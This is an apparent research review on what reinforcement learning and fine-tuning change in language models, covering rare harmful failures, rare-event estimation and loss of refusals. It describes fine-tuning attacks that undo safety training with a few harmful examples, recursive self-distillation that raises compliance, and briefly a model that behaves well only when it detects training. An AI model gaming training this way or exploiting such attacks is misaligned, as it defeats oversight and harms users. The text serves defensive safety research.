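*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning added little new ability by this measure. The paper compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 tries per problem solved about 9 percentage points more problems before training than after. Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. Of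 25 hard grade-school problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5 percent of tries, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

Newer work on mathematics and physics mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model already does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training, but the original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting points and split each gain into finishing within the token limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved,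 and confirmed just 3.5 percent of these gains.

Training does more than sharpen the model's original probabilities. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Sampling from a sharpened version of the original model did no better than taking its most probable token at each step. But when they let the original model write the answer and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two disagreed, at about 4 percent of positions, they recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Just forcing the answer to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. The trained model had learned to make a few choices that the original would not have ranked first, and each one redirected the text that followed. Refusals are similar, since their opening words largely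 determine what comes next.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new behavior comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for reaching the right final letter. The pretrained model had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it solved such problems within 16 tries.

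Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could see how the model improved. It first became better at single steps, mostly on easy problems where it already had some success. Later it began to merge steps, turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused these shortcuts on problems it had never solved. Rejection sampling improved faster than GRPO at first and then stalled. It copies everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

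The hard problems were hard because solving them one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens allowed. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them that way, which Yang would count as finishing. But the shortcuts were new, since the pretraining steps had never included them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

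The other common argument that reinforcement learning creates new behavior is based on long training runs. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, which reported that prolonged training made some previously unreachable problems solvable. Yang analyzed its successor, ProRL v2, and found that on physics, at the token limit used in training, the entire gain came from finishing answers within that limit. This doesn't rule out new abilities in the domains that ProRL v2 trained on more heavily.

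*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts after training than its starting model did in sixteen, and takes this as evidence of new capability. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, because a model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts would still fail all sixteen about 85 percent of the time.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics, whereas the same training after supervised fine-tuning mainly made the model more likely to produce answers it could already reach.

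Developers can also supply what the model lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of a model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and went through the cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) would attribute such gains to the search or new information that changes which answers the model can produce, rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

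*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning may succeed even if the model has never sampled a complete solution, depending on whether it has the component skills and can assemble them. For example, a safety-trained assistant can already write refusals, so it may only have to learn to work out what an unusually worded request means before deciding how to answer.

If so, developers could train on increasingly strange rewordings. Suppose practice on mildly odd wordings raised the chance of refusing the strangest one from 0.001 to 0.05. A group of eight responses would then contain a refusal 34 percent of the time instead of 0.8 percent, and reinforcement learning could then raise the chance further. However, none of these experiments tested refusals, and the plan, like rejection sampling, needs the right prompts and a checker that accepts refusals.

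## Can training remove a failure that the model almost never produces?

The assistant in the running example has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unrelated harmful answer to any prompt. Reinforcement learning can penalize that answer when it appears in a batch, but the rarer the failure becomes, the less often training can penalize it.

### Why punishment fades

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a harmful output only when the model samples it.

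Applying the one-logit model to two outcomes, a safe answer with a reward of 1 and a failure with a reward of 0, shows how slow this becomes. Under expected reward, the failure's probability p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −p²(1 − p)², or about −p² when p is small.

Training lowers the failure's probability, p, at a rate of about p² per unit of time. One factor of p arises because the model has to sample the failure, and the other because lowering the logit of an improbable output removes little probability. As a result, 1/p grows by about 1 per unit of time. Reducing the probability from one in ten to one in a thousand takes about 1,000 units, but reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about 999,000.

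GRPO's normalization helps a little. With groups of eight, the weight it applies can't exceed about 2.6, so reducing the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million still takes about 380,000 units. At that final rate, only one group in 125,000 contains a failure.

Now suppose the developers have a steady supply of failures and lower the log-probability of each one. The update no longer depends on the model sampling the failure, so dp/dt is about −p and the decay is exponential. Reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a million takes ln(1,000), or about 7, units of time.

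Those 7 units don't include the work of finding the failures. If the developers find them by sampling the model, each failure takes 1/p samples on average. At one failure per unit of time, the whole reduction takes about 999,000 samples, so the developers save nothing. They need a source of failures that takes less work than sampling the model.

The loss also affects how quickly training removes a rare failure. Unlikelihood training, an existing method for discouraging unwanted text, minimizes −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. Zhao and colleagues note that its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p), so it weights bad answers by their likelihood. In the two-outcome model, unlikelihood training takes about 999,000 units even with a steady supply of failures. Zhao and colleagues expected it to work poorly on improbable failures and lowered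 log p instead.

### A second model that looks for failures

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, RePULSe, trains a second language model to supply the failures. For each prompt, this proposal model samples several answers and a reward model scores them. Importance weights then make the answers represent a distribution proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(−β r(x, y)),

where π is the model the developers want to improve, r is the reward and β controls how strongly the distribution favors low rewards. With β = 1, an answer that scores 10 points below the safe ones becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to them. A one-in-a-million failure would then make up about 2 percent of the distribution. The proposal model trains to match this distribution, which changes as the main model improves.

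The main model also samples its own answers and minimizes the combined loss

L = −(expected reward) + λ × (average of log π(y | x) over the low-reward answers).

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the probability of the answers that the proposal model found, and treats their distribution as fixed during each update. The weight λ balances the two, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values lowered average performance too much, and smaller ones did little to reduce failures.

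Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the low-reward answers, using the average reward of those answers as the baseline. Bad answers that were better than the worst ones scored above this baseline, so the main model learned to give them. The same thing can happen in a GRPO group with no acceptable answer.

A test of the training method RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a small language model, trained to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens. This limit left few enough possible outputs to calculate the exact probability that the model would use a word from a list consisting mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then nearly stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. The average reward was almost the same for all methods. But the reward came from a toxicity classifier, which does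 not measure usefulness, and by the end the model typically answered "member member" or "contributor contributor".

Larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with answers of up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. For the smaller model, rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, and an answer counted as a failure if its reward was below −5. For the larger model, rewards usually ranged from −10 to 10, and the threshold was −7. RePULSe needs samples from two models at every step, so Zhao and colleagues compared methods at an equal total number of samples. The standard methods made four passes over the prompts, while RePULSe made two and so updated the main model half as many times.

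Even so, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and the probability of failure. Return here is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low failure probabilities. RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds a misleading suffix to the prompt, but this test covered only ten prompts.

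The drift penalty limits how far training can reduce a failure without lowering average return. The policy with the highest return multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/c) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and c is the weight of the penalty. For the larger model, c was 2, so a failure that scores 10 points below the safe answers keeps 1/148 of its starting odds, however long training lasts. Reducing the odds from one in a thousand to one in a million would take a gap of about 14 points. With a smaller gap, the model can reach one in a million only by giving up some return.

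RePULSe's advantage also depended on the main model being close to the end of its useful training. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the drift penalty, the models took longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat standard methods that had made two passes, but it was far behind those that had made four passes and used as many samples as RePULSe.

The search for a one-in-a-million failure is hard to start. If the proposal model begins as a copy of the main model, it almost never produces the failure either. A graded reward can still guide it from slightly bad answers toward worse ones, but a pass-or-fail score gives it nothing to learn from until it happens to sample a failure. A version of RePULSe with a reward threshold did worse in limited tests. Zhao and colleagues expect exploration to be harder when the original model already has few failures. They also warn that because the proposal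 model learns to be harmful, a capable version would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it.

### Averaging over the worst answers

An older approach keeps a single model but trains it to maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. Suppose one assistant scores 10 on 95 answers out of 100 and 0 on the other five, while another always scores 8. The first has the higher average, 9.5 to 8. But its worst ten answers are five zeros and five tens, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5, compared with 8 for the second.

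In the two-outcome model, CVaR equals 1 − p/α when the failure probability p is below α, so its gradient is 1/α times as large as that of the expected reward. Averaging over the worst tenth of answers (α = 0.1) therefore cuts the time to reduce p from one in a thousand to one in a million from 999,000 units to about 99,900. But p still falls at a rate proportional to p², because the model still has to sample the failure. If a batch contains no failures, its worst tenth is the least good safe answers, and training improves those instead.

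Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to language models. Their method samples a full batch of answers but updates the model only on those with the lowest returns. If it did this from the start, the model would see too few good answers to learn from. So they begin with a model fine-tuned on positive examples, train on whole batches for a while, and then gradually shrink the share of each batch they keep to α.

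They tested GPT-2 on completing movie reviews positively and on continuing toxic text without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Risk-averse training produced slightly less fluent text than ordinary reinforcement learning, with a perplexity of 47.4 compared with 44.3. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. Risk-averse training lowered the average return during training but gave better rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning across the prompts as a whole.

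These experiments don't show that the method removes rare failures. In the reported tests of different settings on movie reviews, α was between 0.2 and 0.4, so training used the worst 20 to 40 percent of answers in the batch. The batch mixed answers to many prompts, so its worst answers probably came mostly from difficult prompts rather than from rare mistakes on ordinary ones.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst fraction α of the answers the model might give. They also train one model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious the model is without retraining. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table compares this adjustable model with models trained by Chaudhary and colleagues' method at one fixed α. Each number is the average score over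 the worst 20 or 80 percent of answers, and higher is better.

| Task | Answers scored | Fixed α = 0.1 | Fixed α = 0.9 | Adjustable α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful responses | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Avoiding harmful responses | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive movie reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive movie reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
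| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

Training on the worst tenth improved scores in the tail in all three tasks. It lowered the broader average only for movie reviews, where scores varied so much between runs (standard deviations of about 0.25) that the difference could be due to chance. The adjustable model needed about 8 percent more training time and 1 percent more parameters than a fixed one.

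Liu and colleagues did not train at any α below 0.1 in these experiments. Getting one sample from the tail, on average, takes ten samples per prompt at α = 0.1 and would take a million at α = 0.000001. They leave open how developers should choose α, and report that they found no generally accepted procedure in other fields that use CVaR.

### Measuring a failure that rarely appears

Developers also need to know whether training has removed the failure. If a model produces no failures in n independent answers, developers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million answers without a failure.

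By this standard, the RePULSe experiments were too small to confirm such low rates. The evaluation of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used 10,000 answers from each of five training runs per setting. Even if none of those 50,000 answers had been a failure, the average failure rate could still have been six in 100,000.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues made a model deliberately unsafe and then reweighted its harmful answers, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling in their tests. They made the model unsafe by adding a vector to its internal activations, calculated from the difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding too much of this vector makes harmful answers common but unlike the original model's, so a few answers with very large weights can dominate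 the estimate. To limit this, they mixed the two models' probabilities or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

Researchers can also estimate the failure rate by extrapolating from models that fail more often. They blend the logits of the original model with those of a less safe version, measure the failure rate at several blends, and extend the trend to the original. For example, the failure rate might be 10 percent when the less safe version contributes half of the blend and 0.1 percent when it contributes a quarter. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, the original model's rate is then one in 100,000. On Qwen3-4B, a straight line fit well at rates below 50 percent. Among harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, the method needed up to 30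 times fewer samples than plain sampling to identify the ones the model would sometimes comply with. Identifying those requests is easier than estimating each rate precisely.

Extrapolation can give the wrong rate if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives dangerous instructions directly once in a million answers and inside a fictional story once in 100,000, but the unsafe version always gives them directly. As the blend approaches the unsafe version, only the direct instructions become more common. The extrapolated rate would then be about one in a million, but the true total is 11 in a million.

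A proposed alternative limits how much the blend can raise any token's probability, for example to twice its value in the original model. This would keep the blend from producing almost nothing but the unsafe version's most likely wording. The objection is that this mainly improves the distribution used for importance sampling. The straight line is only an observed pattern in blended logits, and it may not hold with a limit. The limit is also very loose for long answers, because doubling the probability of each token in a 100-token answer makes the whole answer 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

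All these methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead studied failures that occur only on rare inputs. They fed random sequences of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

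Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and reweighted them, worked best. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no example of the failure. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every value of one with every value of the other. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even if no real sample did. This method did better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works with activations, because standard rare-event methods are hard to apply directly to text, which is discrete.

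### Lowering failures that no one has sampled

A good estimate of the failure probability could also serve as a training objective. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that training against an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Training against an estimate made from activations could in principle reduce failures without finding any such input.

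Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference between finding an input that causes an output and estimating that output's probability with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. A language model might have a failure that is just as hard to trigger deliberately. Wu and Hilton studied only single-token outputs in small models, and they did not train any model to lower the estimated probability of an output.

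Ordinary training can also reduce unseen failures through generalization. Suppose a common failure has probability 0.01, a rare one has probability one in a million, and the two share parameters. Expected-reward training takes about 9,900 units of training to reduce the common failure to 0.0001, which lowers its logit by about 4.6. If the rare failure's logit falls by half as much, its probability drops to one in ten million. Training on the rare failure alone would take about 9 million units to produce the same drop. Generalization may therefore reduce very rare failures far more than penalizing them directly.

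In preliminary tests on SmolLM-135M-Instruct, Zhao and colleagues found that penalizing all answers with a reward below −3 reduced answers below −5 more effectively than penalizing only those below −5. They suspect that the model generalized from the milder failures, which are more common and so provide more training examples.

But the two failures might share few relevant parameters, and then the rare one would barely change. Training could even make it more likely. If the rare failure's logit rose by a fifth as much as the common failure's logit fell, the rare failure would become about 2.5 times as likely. The common failure's rate would be the same in all three cases.

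Wu and Hilton cite earlier work showing that adversarial training against one method of finding failures often gives little protection against others. They also describe the more troubling possibility that a model could look for signs that it is in training and behave well only then. Punishing the failures it shows in training might not change how it behaves after release. To detect such a model, they suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might see in use.

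## Does likelihood weighting protect refusals that a model already has?

Fine-tuning can undo safe behavior from earlier training, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. If a developer trains the assistant in the running example on programming problems, it may begin to comply with plainly worded dangerous requests. The small gradients on improbable tokens that slow the learning of a new refusal might also slow the loss of an existing one.

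### Why improbable tokens could do the most damage

If the fine-tuning data contain no dangerous requests, training can change the model's existing refusals only through shared parameters. Examples that move those parameters further therefore pose a greater risk to the refusals.

Under NLL, the average push on the logit of a token v in a given context is

q(v) − π(v),

where q(v) is the token's frequency in the data and π(v) is its probability under the model. The push is large where the data differ from what the model would have written. If the model wrote the data itself, the push averages zero.

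Under the probability-weighted loss, the push is

π(v) × (q(v) − m),

where m is the average probability the model gives to the data's tokens in that context. This push can never exceed π(v), so an improbable token gets only a small push, however common it is in the data. If surprising tokens cause most of the loss of refusals, probability weighting should prevent much of it, and so should data with few surprising tokens.

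When the training data include dangerous prompts, probability weighting itself affects refusals. Suppose a model trains on its own answers to these prompts, so that q equals π. NLL then leaves the model unchanged on average. The weighted loss would reinforce firm refusals but erode hesitant ones, raising the refusal's logit where the model refuses 99 percent of the time and lowering it where the model refuses 40 percent of the time.

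### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how training on surprising data affects safety. The training questions came from two general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples each and no safety-related questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on either the original answers, which are human-written in Dolly, or answers the model had generated itself before fine-tuning. They trained each version for five epochs, or passes over the data, with five random seeds, and measured how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench each model fulfilled.

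Training on the model's own answers raised this share far less. With the self-generated Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer after one epoch but slightly less safe by the end of training than at the start. With the original Dolly answers, it fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the unsafe requests after four epochs, depending on the seed. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the content or format of the data made the model less safe, since the training procedure was the same in both cases.

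This is direct evidence about safety, but it covers only one small model. Fraser and colleagues describe that model as instruction-tuned, yet their link leads to the version without instruction tuning, which would have had fewer refusals to lose. Human and generated answers also differ in style and length, not only in probability. A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers has almost nothing to learn from them, so it may have stayed safe because it barely changed, whereas a useful method has to preserve refusals while the model learns something new.

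### Learning a new task without losing old abilities

Two other studies trained models on new tasks, but they mainly measured general ability. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 374 Python problems and then tested them on mathematics, science questions and database queries. They trained on human-written solutions, the model's own correct solutions, or solutions the model had rephrased. In a fourth version, they kept the human solutions but masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which removed 20 to 24 percent of the tokens. The table shows how much the model's weights changed and the average relative change in its scores on the other tasks.

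| Training data | Gemma 2 2B: weight change | Gemma 2 2B: other tasks | Llama 3 8B: weight change | Llama 3 8B: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 5.69 | −38.2% | 17.75 | −34.7% |
| Rephrased solutions | 5.78 | −3.2% | 7.31 | −5.3% |
| Model's own solutions | 4.03 | −8.1% | 6.53 | +3.1% |
| Human solutions, masked | 0.45 | +0.4% | 0.55 | −0.2% |

Masking improbable tokens prevented nearly all the forgetting and kept the weights close to where they started. But the size of the weight change can't be the whole explanation, because rephrased solutions moved Gemma's weights slightly more than human solutions did and caused less than a tenth as much forgetting.

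The choice of tokens also mattered less than the table suggests. When Wu, Tam and colleagues masked a random quarter of the tokens, Gemma's loss on other tasks shrank from 38.2 to 8.6 percent, and when they masked the most probable quarter it shrank to 7.9 percent. Lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ cut Llama's loss from 34.7 to 1.6 percent with no masking at all. Masking also taught the models little programming. Gemma's score on the target task did not change, and Llama's rose by about 3 percent. (Training on the human solutions lowered both.)

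The one safety test by Wu, Tam and colleagues does not show that masking protects refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning barely changed how often Gemma refused. Gemma refused 98.5 percent of harmful instructions before training, 98.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.7 percent after training with masking. They take this to mean that a model can forget a great deal of mathematics and still refuse. However, the same table shows that the ordinarily fine-tuned Gemma lost only 1.7 percent on other tasks, so they may have tested a version that had forgotten little of anything.

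Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in accuracy on five other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's general knowledge accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered its accuracy on the other tasks by 38.5 points on average. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, raised general knowledge accuracy by 14.6 points with no average drop on the other tasks. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most settings, and a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates also caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, which the model generates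 itself during training.

They explain the difference with a model whose probability distribution has two humps, one for existing abilities and one near the new task. Reinforcement learning slides the second hump toward the target and leaves the first in place, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the first hump to cover the target. But with a single hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and with two humps it also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already produced.

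Generating the data once from the starting model did not prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own accepted answers to general-knowledge questions, more than the 28.9 points it lost with the larger model's answers. In tests with two Qwen models, generating new answers at the start of every epoch left little or no forgetting. The result for answers generated once conflicts with what Wu, Tam and colleagues found. The learning rate may explain part of the gap, since Chen and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for their smaller models, five times the rate used for Llama's results in the table. They also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but made the model learn less.

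Two of the five other tasks in the general-knowledge experiment were safety tests, but Chen and colleagues report only the average. That average still limits the possible outcomes, because if the GRPO-trained Llama had lost 10 points on each safety test, it would have had to gain an average of about 7 points on the other three tasks to show no overall drop.

All three studies changed the data or masked tokens, and none compared NLL with a probability-weighted loss. Their results make it plausible that such a loss would preserve existing refusals, but only Fraser and colleagues measured a clear difference in safety.

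### Harmless answers that replace refusals

*Safety Offset Learning* gives a more specific account of how benign data weaken refusals. When a model tends to refuse a harmless request and the training data contain a helpful answer to it, training makes the model more likely to comply. The model may then become more likely to comply with harmful requests too.

To test this, the researchers prepared four versions of each of 100 harmless requests, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more inclined to refuse each version than the last. They paired every version with the same helpful answers to make four datasets. After 250 training steps on each dataset, a language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit assistance).

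| Harmless requests refused before training | Typical probability per token of a fixed refusal | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| 18% | 0.41 | 1.62 |
| 49% | 0.56 | 1.72 |
| 88% | 0.77 | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before and 1.00 after training on the requests in their original wording. The helpful answers did more damage when the refusal had been more probable, although each row comes from a single training run.

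Probability weighting would shrink the gradients on these examples most. As a rough illustration, the refusal rate can stand for the probability of a refusal opening, with the remaining probability on a helpful opening. From the first row to the last, the gradient on the helpful opening then grows about fifteenfold under NLL (from 0.06 to 0.88) but less than doubles under the probability-weighted loss (from 0.056 to 0.106). The experiment used only NLL, so the benefit of weighting is an inference.

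But improbable answers did not always do damage. In another experiment, the model at first refused 94 percent of one set of harmless requests and 91 percent of a second set. It failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests after training on helpful answers to the first set, but 69 percent after training on helpful answers to the second. The requests in the first set had a predictable surface feature that triggered the refusals, and the researchers think the model learned to disregard that feature instead of becoming more compliant in general. Improbable answers are therefore most dangerous when the model can't learn them through a narrow change of this kind.

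Developers sometimes want to train on helpful answers to harmless requests, because this is the natural way to reduce over-refusal. A loss that protects refusals from such examples would also protect mistaken refusals.

### Weighting as a defense against harmful examples

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihood weighting to protect refusals. The paper considers companies that let customers fine-tune a model on data they upload. A few harmful examples in that data, each pairing a dangerous request with a compliant answer, can undo the model's safety training.

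A safety-trained model gives such an answer a low probability compared with a refusal. *Antibody* therefore weights each example in a batch in proportion to

π(y | x) / π(refusal | x),

where y is the answer in the data and the refusal is a stock sentence, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Unlike DFT, the method compares the answer with a refusal, so an unusual answer to a harmless question can keep a high weight as long as a refusal would be even less likely. Before any customer data arrive, an extra stage of safety training also reduces the gradients that harmful examples will produce.

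Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80 percent grade-school mathematics and 20 percent harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, a moderation model flagged 23.9 percent of the answers to 699 malicious prompts. Part of the extra safety training lowered this to 13.0 percent, and adding the weights lowered it to 4.4 percent. The weights also reduced accuracy in mathematics from 16.0 to 13.8 percent. The complete method, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated attack, lowered the share of flagged answers to 1.2 percent, with 15.1 percent accuracy in mathematics.

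The defense was weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The moderation model flagged 24.2 percent of answers there, compared with 39.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.4 percent with an existing defense that mixes safety examples into the training. *Antibody* also began to fail at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

The weights depend entirely on what the model currently refuses. The next table applies the formula to five hypothetical training examples. For simplicity, it compares only the openings of the answers, whereas the actual method uses whole answers.

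| Training example | Chance of refusal before training | Relative weight | Should the model learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer to an ordinary request | 0.1% | 999 | Yes |
| Harmful answer to a plainly worded dangerous request | 99% | 0.01 | No |
| Helpful answer to a harmless request the model wrongly refuses | 95% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Harmful answer to an unusually worded dangerous request | 1% | 99 | No |
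| Refusal of an unusually worded dangerous request | 1% | 1 | Yes |

Only the first two of the five weights are what the developers want. A helpful answer that would correct over-refusal looks much like an attack. A harmful answer to the unusual wording gets a high weight because the model would have given a similar answer anyway. The new refusal gets a weight of about 1 because the formula compares one refusal with another, and it would have almost no influence in a batch with ordinary requests. Nguyen and colleagues designed the weights for customers' data, which would not normally include developers' own corrections. Using them for safety training would preserve the model's existing mistakes as well as its refusals.

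### Refusals lost through self-distillation

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a case in which a model trained on its own safe answers did not stay safe. This suggests that surprising data is not the only threat to refusals.

In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt plus extra text, the student receives only the prompt, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step. Developers use the method to make a model behave as if its prompt included a helpful hint.

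The main experiments used 20 harmful prompts that each model initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless cue, either the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". The researchers then tested compliance on SORRY-Bench, which shared no prompts with the training set. With "Excellent" as the cue and answers sampled from the teacher, compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 14B. When the student generated the answers, making the data on-policy, compliance still rose with the same cue, to between 47 and 57 percent.

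Several controls narrow down the cause:

- With the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.
- In preliminary tests, training on random harmless prompts caused no misalignment. Mixing such prompts with the harmful ones did not prevent it.
- Harmless prompts that the researchers had selected for their expected effect on safety did cause it. Qwen3 14B then complied with up to 83 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests.
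- Performance on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact, so the models had not broken down in general.

Replacing the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals also raised Qwen3 14B's compliance, to as much as 64 percent. In the Qwen3 family, the effect grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported figures from the most harmful epoch of training, the one with the highest combined score on two safety benchmarks. They excluded versions that produced too much nonsense, which longer training eventually causes. Compliance can also overstate the danger. The Qwen model trained on selected harmless prompts scored only 24 percent on the second benchmark, which rates how harmful each answer is.

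They suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that recursion amplifies the shift. The trained models did differ from the originals mostly in those tokens. For example, if in each round the cue lowered the log-odds of refusing by 0.1 and the student matched the teacher exactly, a refusal rate of 99 percent would fall to 50 percent after about 46 rounds.

But this doesn't explain why the models shift toward compliance. When the researchers added the harmless cues to prompts for the original models, compliance stayed level or fell. If the cues had kept that effect throughout training, refusals should have held steady or increased, so the cues' influence must have changed during training. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis and don't establish which properties of a cue cause the problem.

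The method differs from rejection sampling in three relevant ways. First, it has no check that could discard an answer once the model starts to comply. Second, training changes the student only because the teacher is given a cue, without which the two would be identical. Third, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so a compliant opening can become more likely even if it never appears in a sample.

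The model initially gave mostly safe answers to the training prompts and rarely complied, but compliance became common. Finite sampling and sharpening would both have favored the refusals, so loss of rare behavior is not the cause.

The result probably differs from Fraser and colleagues' because of the cue and the changing training answers. Their model trained on a fixed set of answers, which kept it near its starting point. In recursive self-distillation, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so no single step has to include much text to which the model assigns low probability. Chen and colleagues also generated new answers during training, but they kept only correct ones and gave the model no cue.

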